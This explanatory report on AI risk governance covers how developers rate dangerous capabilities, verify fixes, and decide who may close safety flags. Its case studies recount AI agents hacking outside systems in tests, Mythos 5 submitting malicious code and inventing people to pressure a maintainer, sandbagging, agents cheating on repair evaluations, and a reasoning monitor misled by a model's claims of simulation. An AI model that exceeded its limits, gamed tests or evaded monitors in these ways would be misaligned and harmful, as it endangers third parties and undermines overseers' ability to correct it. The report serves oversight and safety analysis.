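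A precautionary rating is awkward to remove because it was assigned without definitive evidence. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High on that basis, so a continued lack of definitive evidence can't justify lowering the rating later. A good reason to lower it would be a trial in which novices who used the model did no better at relevant, harmless laboratory work than novices who had only the tools available in 2021. The trial would need enough participants to detect a difference that mattered.

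### Why a negative test can mislead

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would catch a dangerous model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model is above a threshold, and its tests never flag a model below it. If the tests would catch 90 percent of models above the threshold, a clean result lowers the chance to 4 percent. If they would catch 20 percent, it lowers the chance only to 26 percent.

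Weak elicitation is a common reason for a low catch rate. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. In the simulated cyberattacks in OpenAI's card, for example, GPT-5's mini version did much better than the full model. With hints, the mini version was the first OpenAI model to solve the scenario involving an online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model typically worked through its solutions more briefly. If so, the full model's poor score partly reflected a tendency that an attacker might be able to change.

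The number of attempts matters as well. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts when OpenAI first tested it on one of these scenarios, then succeeded in one of 30 attempts in a later round. A model with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 in a row 58 percent of the time, so the first result was not good evidence that the model couldn't carry out the attack.

Testers often use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which its developer has trained not to refuse dangerous requests. This version is meant to reveal the model's full ability, but it sometimes scores lower than the ordinary version. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 42.9 percent, while the ordinary version scored 53.7 percent. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a similar gap. The ordinary versions rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could raise scores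 very little, and the extra training may have reduced some ability. On SecureBio's longer tasks, however, the ordinary GPT-5 refused every request, so testers could measure its ability only with the helpful-only version. A tester therefore needs to try both versions and use the higher score.

Tests that run one agent at a time also do not measure what a group can achieve. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries on a message board, and a single agent's score would not have reflected the help it got from those shared discoveries.

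Even good elicitation can't fix a saturated test, on which models score so high that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard test for forbidden content was saturated. A developer can't use a saturated capability test to rule out a danger, so it has to find a harder one. But a developer that replaces each test as soon as models pass it may never reach a result that it accepts as proof of danger. SecureBio had already made one of its virology tests harder before GPT-5's release, and every model in OpenAI's comparison still beat the median expert. OpenAI should state in advance which combination of scores would count as definitive evidence.

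A model might also recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real score. For example, if a model scored 70 percent on difficult harmless biology questions but only 20 percent on equally difficult dangerous ones, the tester could use 70 percent as the upper bound. The tester would need to be confident that the two sets were equally difficult, and the comparison would not catch a model that held back on both.

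When tests can't settle a rating, developers rely on the opinions of their own staff. OpenAI defines High in self-improvement as being as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career assistant, a standard that lends itself to a survey. Researchers who use a model all day see how it performs on real work, including failures that no test covers. But they also want their employer's model to be released, and they may compare it with what they expected last month instead of with the definition.

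The developer can also bias the results by following up only some of the answers. Suppose 4 of 20 engineers say that a model has reached the threshold. Managers interview those four, find that three misread the question, and the company reports one dissenter out of 20. If nobody interviews the other 16, any mistakes that made the model look safer stay in the results. The company should interview a random sample of both groups and publish the original count beside the corrected one. It also shouldn't decide by majority, because one engineer who has watched the model do a month's research may know more than 19 who haven't.

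### Four reasons a rating can fall

New evidence is the simplest reason to lower a rating. A better test may show that the model lacks an ability its developer feared it had.

Better safeguards can also lower a model's risk rating, but not its capability rating. Filters that block dangerous answers make harm less likely without making the model less capable. OpenAI covers a model's capabilities and its safeguards in separate reports. Lowering a capability rating because the safeguards work would be circular, since the lower rating would remove the requirement to keep them.

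The developer can also redefine the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a category for further research. It argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. An outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the company could reasonably handle persuasion through its terms of service, and that persuasion was hard to test before release. Those are fair reasons for not measuring persuasion, but dropping the category did not reduce any model's ability to persuade.

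Anthropic reworded a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concedes that its models may give such people significant uplift but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old one. The new wording could still be the better measure, because a good textbook also helps significantly but cannot replace an expert. But when a developer changes a threshold, it should report how its current models rate under both versions, so that readers can tell whether a change in rating came from the models or the definition.

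Finally, people may look at the same evidence and change their minds. This is legitimate if they find a mistake in the earlier reasoning, and the record should then identify the mistake. Otherwise, a changed judgement is hard to distinguish from impatience with the safeguards.

A developer can also weaken its safeguards without lowering the rating. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

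Interpreting a rating's requirements narrowly can have the same effect as lowering the rating. After OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity in February 2026, critics claimed that the company had skipped the required protections against a model that acts against its developers' intentions. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, OpenAI replied that those protections applied only "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which the model had not demonstrated. OpenAI's framework uses that phrase in describing the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition for large-scale internal use, so the critics' reading is closer to the text.

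### The reported downgrade of GPT-5

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, although employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises the claim without specifying which rating OpenAI lowered. Business Today's summary says that OpenAI had labelled the model "potentially high-risk" but does not mention a downgrade.

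OpenAI may have withdrawn the High rating in biology. This would have been a large step, because the framework no longer has "medium" or "low" levels, and a model that is not rated High does not need the special safeguards. OpenAI might instead have lowered an internal estimate of the risk remaining with the safeguards in place, which would have left the High rating unchanged.

The published system card slightly favours the second explanation. When OpenAI added a section to it on April 24, 2026, it kept the precautionary High rating in the card and didn't mention a downgrade. However, a system card mainly describes a model at launch, and OpenAI may not update it when an internal rating changes. The public evidence therefore shows only that the newspaper reported a downgrade of some kind, not that OpenAI withdrew the High rating.

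ChatGPT's answers are better documented. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) lists the newspaper's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and bioweapons researchers. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, and some received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Specialists in biology and counterterrorism later judged some of the answers lethally accurate, according to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the article.

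Accurate answers are evidence that GPT-5 could provide dangerous information and that its safeguards sometimes let it through. OpenAI would have needed stronger evidence in the other direction before lowering either of the two ratings in question. But accurate answers do not prove that GPT-5 deserved a High rating. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons, and instructions for a poison may have been available in 2021.

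Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. That is a real drawback, and OpenAI could reasonably consider it when deciding how strict its filters should be, but it doesn't affect how much a novice could do with the model's help.

An OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions that could hurt people, evaluates every model before release, and can detect and stop attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. Her response, as reported by Antena 3, doesn't address the downgrade. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing the rating's name, its old and new levels, and the evidence for the change, none of which would be useful to someone planning a poisoning.

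### Anthropic's corrected rating

Anthropic raised a risk rating after discovering that it had overlooked part of its own operation. Its February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from its models as "very low". In August it revised that rating to "low", according to The Next Web.

Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a less sophisticated attacker.

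The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so these platforms could not have produced any alerts, however badly someone misused the models. The February report did not include the platforms as a source of risk. Listing every place where people could use the models and checking whether the filters ran there would probably have exposed the gap. That check is routine, so "very low" was a premature conclusion.

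Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had written in the old conversations on the platforms. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers so that the developer can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes.

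The search was worth doing, but Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. The attacker's conversations would then have been among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, which staff only sampled. The 30 they read were clean, but that result is compatible with about 35 concerning ones among the other 348. Reading all 378 would have taken perhaps a few days. The search also depended on Claude Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous conversations, so the model's miss rate matters as much as the number of transcripts it marked.

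Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised the February rating, because finding one such gap made it more likely that others existed. That inference is right, and a second incident supports it. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological filters.

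In the same August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the current risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This change was also from "very low" to "low", but it is separate from the correction. Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and raised the rating because it had become less certain, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to a review of the report that Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to write, senior staff had argued on both sides.

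### OpenAI's cyber rating from July to September 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts argued that OpenAI's models had already passed Critical, the highest threshold in its framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, High in cybersecurity. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI did not answer directly but promised a technical report after its review.

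A model reaches the Critical rating in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the breach might not have involved flaws of every severity. His doubt affects only the first definition. Under the second, the question is whether the plan was new and whether Hugging Face counts as well defended. The agents had even less direction than the definition assumes, since nobody had given them the goal of attacking the company. But they found working credentials in public data, which makes a target easier to break into. The threshold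 also describes what "a model" can do, and OpenAI's framework doesn't explain how to rate 700 copies working together.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. He was right to expect that explanation from OpenAI, because a real attack on another company's servers is stronger evidence of ability than any test on a simulated network. By July, OpenAI could no longer rely on its models having failed a test.

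On August 7, OpenAI next announced that it could not rule out that a different, then-unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers and limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

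"Cannot rule out" functioned as a precautionary rating, though OpenAI didn't call it one, and the precaution began 25 days before the company reached a conclusion. OpenAI had used the same approach with GPT-5 to prepare for a danger it expected, but with Astra it was limiting the use of a model that already existed inside the company. A Critical rating matters most there, because development itself is supposed to stop until suitable safeguards exist.

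Astra's rating doesn't answer Calvin's question about the model that led the July attack. That model was never meant for release, so it had no launch, which is when OpenAI would normally have published the model's rating.

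## Checking that a fix works before closing the flag

After a developer repairs a flagged problem, it has to check whether the repair worked. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of the July 7 restart, because the company had tested the repaired server far more than the agents' behaviour. A better check would start before the repair and continue after the system is back in use.

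### A verification sequence

The hypothetical coding agent from earlier looked for passwords when it got stuck, and its developer has now retrained it to ask for help instead. Before closing the flag as fixed, the analyst can go through eight steps, each of which catches a different mistake.

1. Reproduce the failure. She gives the old version of the agent the task it got stuck on and counts how often it opens a password file. If it never does, a clean result after the repair will mean nothing.
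2. Name the cause. She changes one condition at a time, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the instructions, to see which one matters. This catches a repair aimed at the wrong thing.
3. Apply the fix by itself. If the developer also changes the agent's tools that day, nobody can tell which change helped, and someone may later undo the one that did.
4. Rerun the original case. This catches a fix that does nothing or that never reached the machines in use.
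5. Run new variants that the people who made the fix have not seen. These catch a fix that works only on the examples they had in front of them.
6. Check for side effects. The retrained agent may now ask for help with every task, or look for customer data instead of passwords.
7. Watch the system in use. Real work includes situations that nobody thought to test.
8. Close the flag with written conditions for reopening it. Otherwise a later change can bring the problem back while the register still lists it as fixed.

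The analyst can also use the first step to work out how many reruns she needs. If the old agent opened password files in 30 percent of attempts, an ineffective fix would still produce ten clean reruns only 3 percent of the time. If the old agent did so in only 5 percent of attempts, she would need 59 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5 percent.

To cover the variants, *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a forum post on verification and validation, suggests dividing possible situations into categories and training the model on the categories where it does badly. The developer then checks the fix on random situations from those categories that were not in the training data. For the password agent, the categories could combine five kinds of obstacle, four kinds of secret and six hiding places, giving 120 combinations, few enough to sample every one. According to the post,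 this would not deal with a model that deliberately works around the tests.

### Why AI fixes pass weak checks

The easiest way to repair a model is to train it on the examples it failed. If the developer trains the password agent on the twelve runs in the log, the agent may learn to leave files named "passwords" alone but still open one named "keys". Rerunning the twelve cases would miss this failure and give a perfect score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a version of this problem in which AI agents repaired small models, and repairs developed against a single test did not carry over to other cases.

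Filters have a similar weakness because they can match the wording of a request but miss its purpose. A filter that blocks requests to put someone in a "bikini" may allow requests to show them "dressed for the beach". It may also block a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue. Rerunning the original requests would reveal neither problem.

A model may also learn to recognise the test. If the analyst's dummy passwords all look alike, the agent might leave them alone but take real ones. More reruns would then only make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. In some experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made the model better at recognising when it was being evaluated.

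Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises at Anthropic, newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have avoided those actions in a real network, or they might have reasoned their way to the false conclusion that it was simulated too.

### Whether fixes hold on unseen cases

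In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues chose ten well-known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to repair a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and sent it to a separate program for scoring on three to five public tests.

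The researchers scored a repair on each test by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so a model that went from 60 to 80 percent had closed half the gap. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a repair scored zero overall if there was even one test it did not improve. They disqualified repairs that significantly reduced the model's ability in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

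The researchers then tested the repairs on cases the agents had not worked on. On a test hidden from the agents, the top-ranked repair outperformed the unrepaired model for all ten behaviours. Repaired models also did better for almost every behaviour in simulated conversations of up to five turns, run with an auditing tool called Petri. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

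This is good evidence that repairs for known problems can carry over to new cases. But doing better than an unrepaired model is a low bar for closing a flag. When the researchers used sycophancy to test which parts of their set-up mattered, the complete set-up closed 23 percent of the gap in one comparison and 29 percent in another. A developer could truthfully report an improvement of that size while most of the problem remained.

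A hidden test also stops being hidden once someone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used theirs to pick which of the leading repairs to try in Petri, so they treat Petri as the real test. But in a separate experiment, an agent spent about 60 hours using Petri itself to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. That version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but because Petri was the target, the score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in unseen cases.

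The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance, which is the same mistake as rerunning a failed check until it passes. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test's format. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so the 39 include only cheating that the monitor recognised.

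Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their study also covers only problems for which good tests already exist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on tasks where people cannot easily check the work may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Such errors would leave the developer confident in a repair that had failed.

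### Grok's image restrictions

In January 2026, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after users had made it produce sexualised images of real women and children. xAI began on January 9 by limiting image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

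On January 14, xAI announced that it had stopped "the Grok account", which replies to users on X, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quoted the statement accurately, but readers could take its headline to mean that xAI had restricted Grok everywhere.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested the chatbot. They uploaded photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters findings, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had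 told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

These were easy cases for a safeguard, because the reporters stated the harmful purpose outright. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, so refusing was technically possible.

The drop from 82 to 67 percent is weak evidence of progress. A difference that large would appear at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed, and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what it had changed between rounds. The second round, two weeks later, is the fairer test because the first began on the day of the announcement, when xAI may still have been introducing the restrictions.

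xAI's restrictions had an effect on Grok's public account, which Reuters found was no longer producing the same flood of images. A check limited to public posts would therefore have passed. Trying the same request in the chatbot, an obvious variant, would have shown that the problem remained there.

Reuters had no count of how often the chatbot complied before January 14, so its test cannot show whether the restrictions reduced the problem in the chatbot. xAI could have checked this in its own logs, but it replied to Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Many officials welcomed the restrictions when xAI announced them, but the European Commission said it would assess them carefully, and it opened an investigation into X on January 26.

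### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, found and repaired a fault in its software, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. US law requires drivers to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The first known case was on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17.

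Austin school officials reported at least three more illegal school bus passings after the update was complete, according to The Washington Times (2025). CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reported that one was on December 1 and that the district's total since the start of the school year had reached 19. That is a little more than one a week over about fifteen weeks. Three in the weeks after the update is not clearly a slower rate, although the numbers are small and the amount of driving may have changed.

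The recall report links 12 police citations to the fault, the last on November 14. Either the later passings had another cause or Waymo had not yet connected them to the fault. In both cases, Waymo had evidence that children were still in danger, whether or not the original fault had been fixed.

On December 5, Waymo announced a voluntary recall. It said it believed its recent updates were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered software that Waymo had already replaced, so it did not change any car. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A comparison with human drivers could help justify accepting some risk, but it is not evidence that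 the repair worked.

Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported that NHTSA had given Waymo until January 20 to explain how it handles stopped school buses. Eight days before the deadline, another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin while children were boarding.

This time the car stopped first, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

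The November repair may have worked as intended that morning, since the car did wait. But Waymo's cars sometimes rely on answers from remote staff, and a test of the driving software alone would have missed a wrong answer. The test needed to include the staff, for example by showing them recorded video of buses with their signals on and off and counting the mistakes. As of March 2026, the board was still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin.

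### Two responses to the hacking-test incidents

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems during tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but Irregular had misconfigured them. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a Bloomberg event in London that the fix was "actually very straightforward" and that Irregular had solved the issue "during the same day where everything happened".

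Lahav presumably meant the day Irregular found the error. Anthropic later found a similar incident from January 2026 in a test built by the same partner, so models could reach the internet in some of these tests for about six months before anyone noticed.

Besides changing a setting, Irregular paused the tests, started an audit and added safeguards, according to a statement from OpenAI on August 4. By then it had also told OpenAI that the issues it had identified were "no longer active", although the audit was still going on. Lahav has disclosed few technical details, so outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular checked that the fix worked by trying to reach the internet from every one of its test environments. After its own incident, Meta promised independent checks that test environments are isolated, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project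 in test*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools for a hacking exercise. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

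AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused.

Correcting the instructions for AISI's exercise would not have been enough to stop agents from breaking its limits. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within those limits, but agents also broke them in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also set out to look for similar behaviour in old tests, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts.

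In October, AISI published an experiment on why Mythos 5 had attacked the project. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far and let it continue. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked whether continuing would be harmful, the model often said yes and continued anyway.

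This result rules out clearer instructions as a fix, which might have worked if the model had attacked only because it thought the target was part of the exercise. In Anthropic's own replays, published the same day, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Both experiments began after the model had been working for a long time, so they don't show how often a new run would get that far. AISI also cautions that its findings may not apply outside hacking tests.

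On July 30, Anthropic called the Irregular incidents closer to operational failures, since Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. This was an improvement, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause and had no basis for closing the problem as fixed.

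Irregular closed a flag about its network. This was a useful repair, since Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. AISI contained its incident just as quickly but left open why the models behaved as they did. Neither organisation can retrain other companies' models, so Anthropic and OpenAI have to fix the behaviour.

Correcting the network setting or understanding the models better would not have told staff that an attack was under way. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common factor in the incidents was a lack of monitoring. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. It also found that a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards,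 would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led that monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

### Effectiveness checks and reopening

ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to review whether a corrective action was effective and to verify that it did not make the device less safe or impair its performance. US device regulations have incorporated the standard since February 2026. Under it, a company that installs a new part in every infusion pump still has to find out whether the pumps have stopped failing.

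Waymo's recall report gives the dates on which every car received the new software and mentions "successful validation", but omits what Waymo tested, what result it required and what result it got. An effectiveness check might have required no illegal passings in the next 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses. By the rule of three, even a clean result would have been compatible with a rate of about one illegal passing per 1,000 encounters. The January 12 event would have counted against the repair even though it had a different cause.

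An AI developer has to repeat this check more often than a pump manufacturer because it keeps retraining its models and giving them new tools. Before its incident, for example, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A written rule to reconsider the decision for each more capable model would have prompted AISI to do so before the July tests.

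For the password agent, the closing note could list these conditions for reopening the flag:

- the agent opens any credential it does not need, by any route;
- the developer retrains the agent or replaces the model behind it;
- the agent gets new tools, wider access or a new group of users;
- someone switches off or changes the monitor that watches for the behaviour.

The developer should name a person to look out for each condition, since nobody may notice a monitor that has gone quiet.

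When a model update reopens a flag, the check can begin with an automatic rerun of the saved tests. An analyst needs to step in only if a test fails or the update has made the old tests irrelevant. This limits the extra work for developers, who may object that they update models so often that such flags would never stay closed. Once engineers have used a test variant to improve the agent, it no longer counts as unseen, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

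## Who has authority to close a flag or restart work

The analyst can collect the evidence for closing the password flag herself, but someone else should approve closing it. This approval, called a sign-off, records who made the decision. If the flag concerns a single coding agent, a manager's sign-off may be enough. If it concerns a dangerous model or a halted training run, the decision usually goes to executives, who depend on other people to report the evidence to them.

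### OpenAI's chain of approval

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) decides. Leadership can reject the group's advice and accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

Letting OpenAI's leadership act without the review group makes one identifiable person responsible for the result and keeps a slow committee from delaying an urgent shutdown. But it also lets leadership approve a release before the group has finished its review. OpenAI could avoid this by letting leadership skip the group only to stop something.

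Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who keeps advising against releases therefore depends on the person who wants those releases to reappoint her. She can still give honest advice, but the group isn't independent of the people whose decisions it reviews. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence but doesn't have to.

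The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. That power is useful only if the committee hears about a decision in time. Under the framework, the committee is supposed to have "visibility into processes", but leadership doesn't have to report each recommendation it rejects.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. But the chair makes the final decision within the group, and no rule requires a record of who disagreed or why. If four of seven members opposed a release and the chair recommended it anyway, leadership might read only the chair's reasons. Recording dissent would also help anyone who later reopened the question, because they could start by checking whether the objection had turned out to be right.

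Most flags never reach this group, because the framework mainly covers releases and models close to a dangerous threshold. On June 27, on-call staff decided that the hacking test could continue. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to clarify who may make such decisions when a model misbehaves, including pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems and "approving restoration". The plan does not assign these decisions to anyone.

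Staff who answer an emergency page can already end an experiment. Restarting one should be harder, because a mistaken stop wastes some hours of work, while a mistaken restart can repeat the incident. A sensible rule would let any responder stop an experiment but require approval from someone outside the team that wants it resumed before it could restart.

OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. Depending on severity, staff would contain the problem at once, reduce it during training, or deal with it before the next run. The last option needs care because the current run may keep rewarding the behaviour until it finishes, as may have happened before the Hugging Face attack.

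By November 2026, OpenAI required models to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If "may" means this step is optional, some models could advance without the group seeing the evidence.

### The framework rewrite and the Preparedness team

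In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had one. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra and the Hugging Face breach as the two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent.

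The delay affects sign-off because the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. If the company specifies them while a valuable model is waiting, the people who want to resume work also help decide which safeguards are good enough. Outside reviewers could reduce this conflict. OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations in the revision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

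OpenAI also reorganised the staff who assess these risks, though it disputes the extent of the change. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

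Under both accounts, separate leads could handle separate subjects. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture, although Jain could have it if everything reaches her. The Hugging Face agents combined hacking with forbidden cooperation, so the cybersecurity lead and the researchers who study misaligned behaviour could both fail to take up a flag about them. A shared boss can prevent that only if someone recognises that the flag needs to go to her.

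OpenAI's staff also have to work with two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act, while the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Staff could close a flag under one framework when it should stay open under the other, so the closing note should state which one they applied.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic followed in the second half of 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, together made the final decision on whether to release a model. If they decided to release it, they had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust the report on its capabilities before the release, along with feedback from staff and any outside experts. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust elects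 some of the company's directors.

The policy did not require the board or the trust to approve the release. But an objection in the staff feedback would reach people outside the management chain before the model came out, which OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave the decision to committees. A model that had reached a dangerous level could become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" judged its safety case adequate. The framework named three councils that might review the company's response to a warning, but did not specify which had the final word, what would happen if they disagreed, or whether dissent had to be recorded. A committee can restrain an impatient executive, but its members may not feel personally responsible for the decision.

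### OpenAI's August restart and September pause

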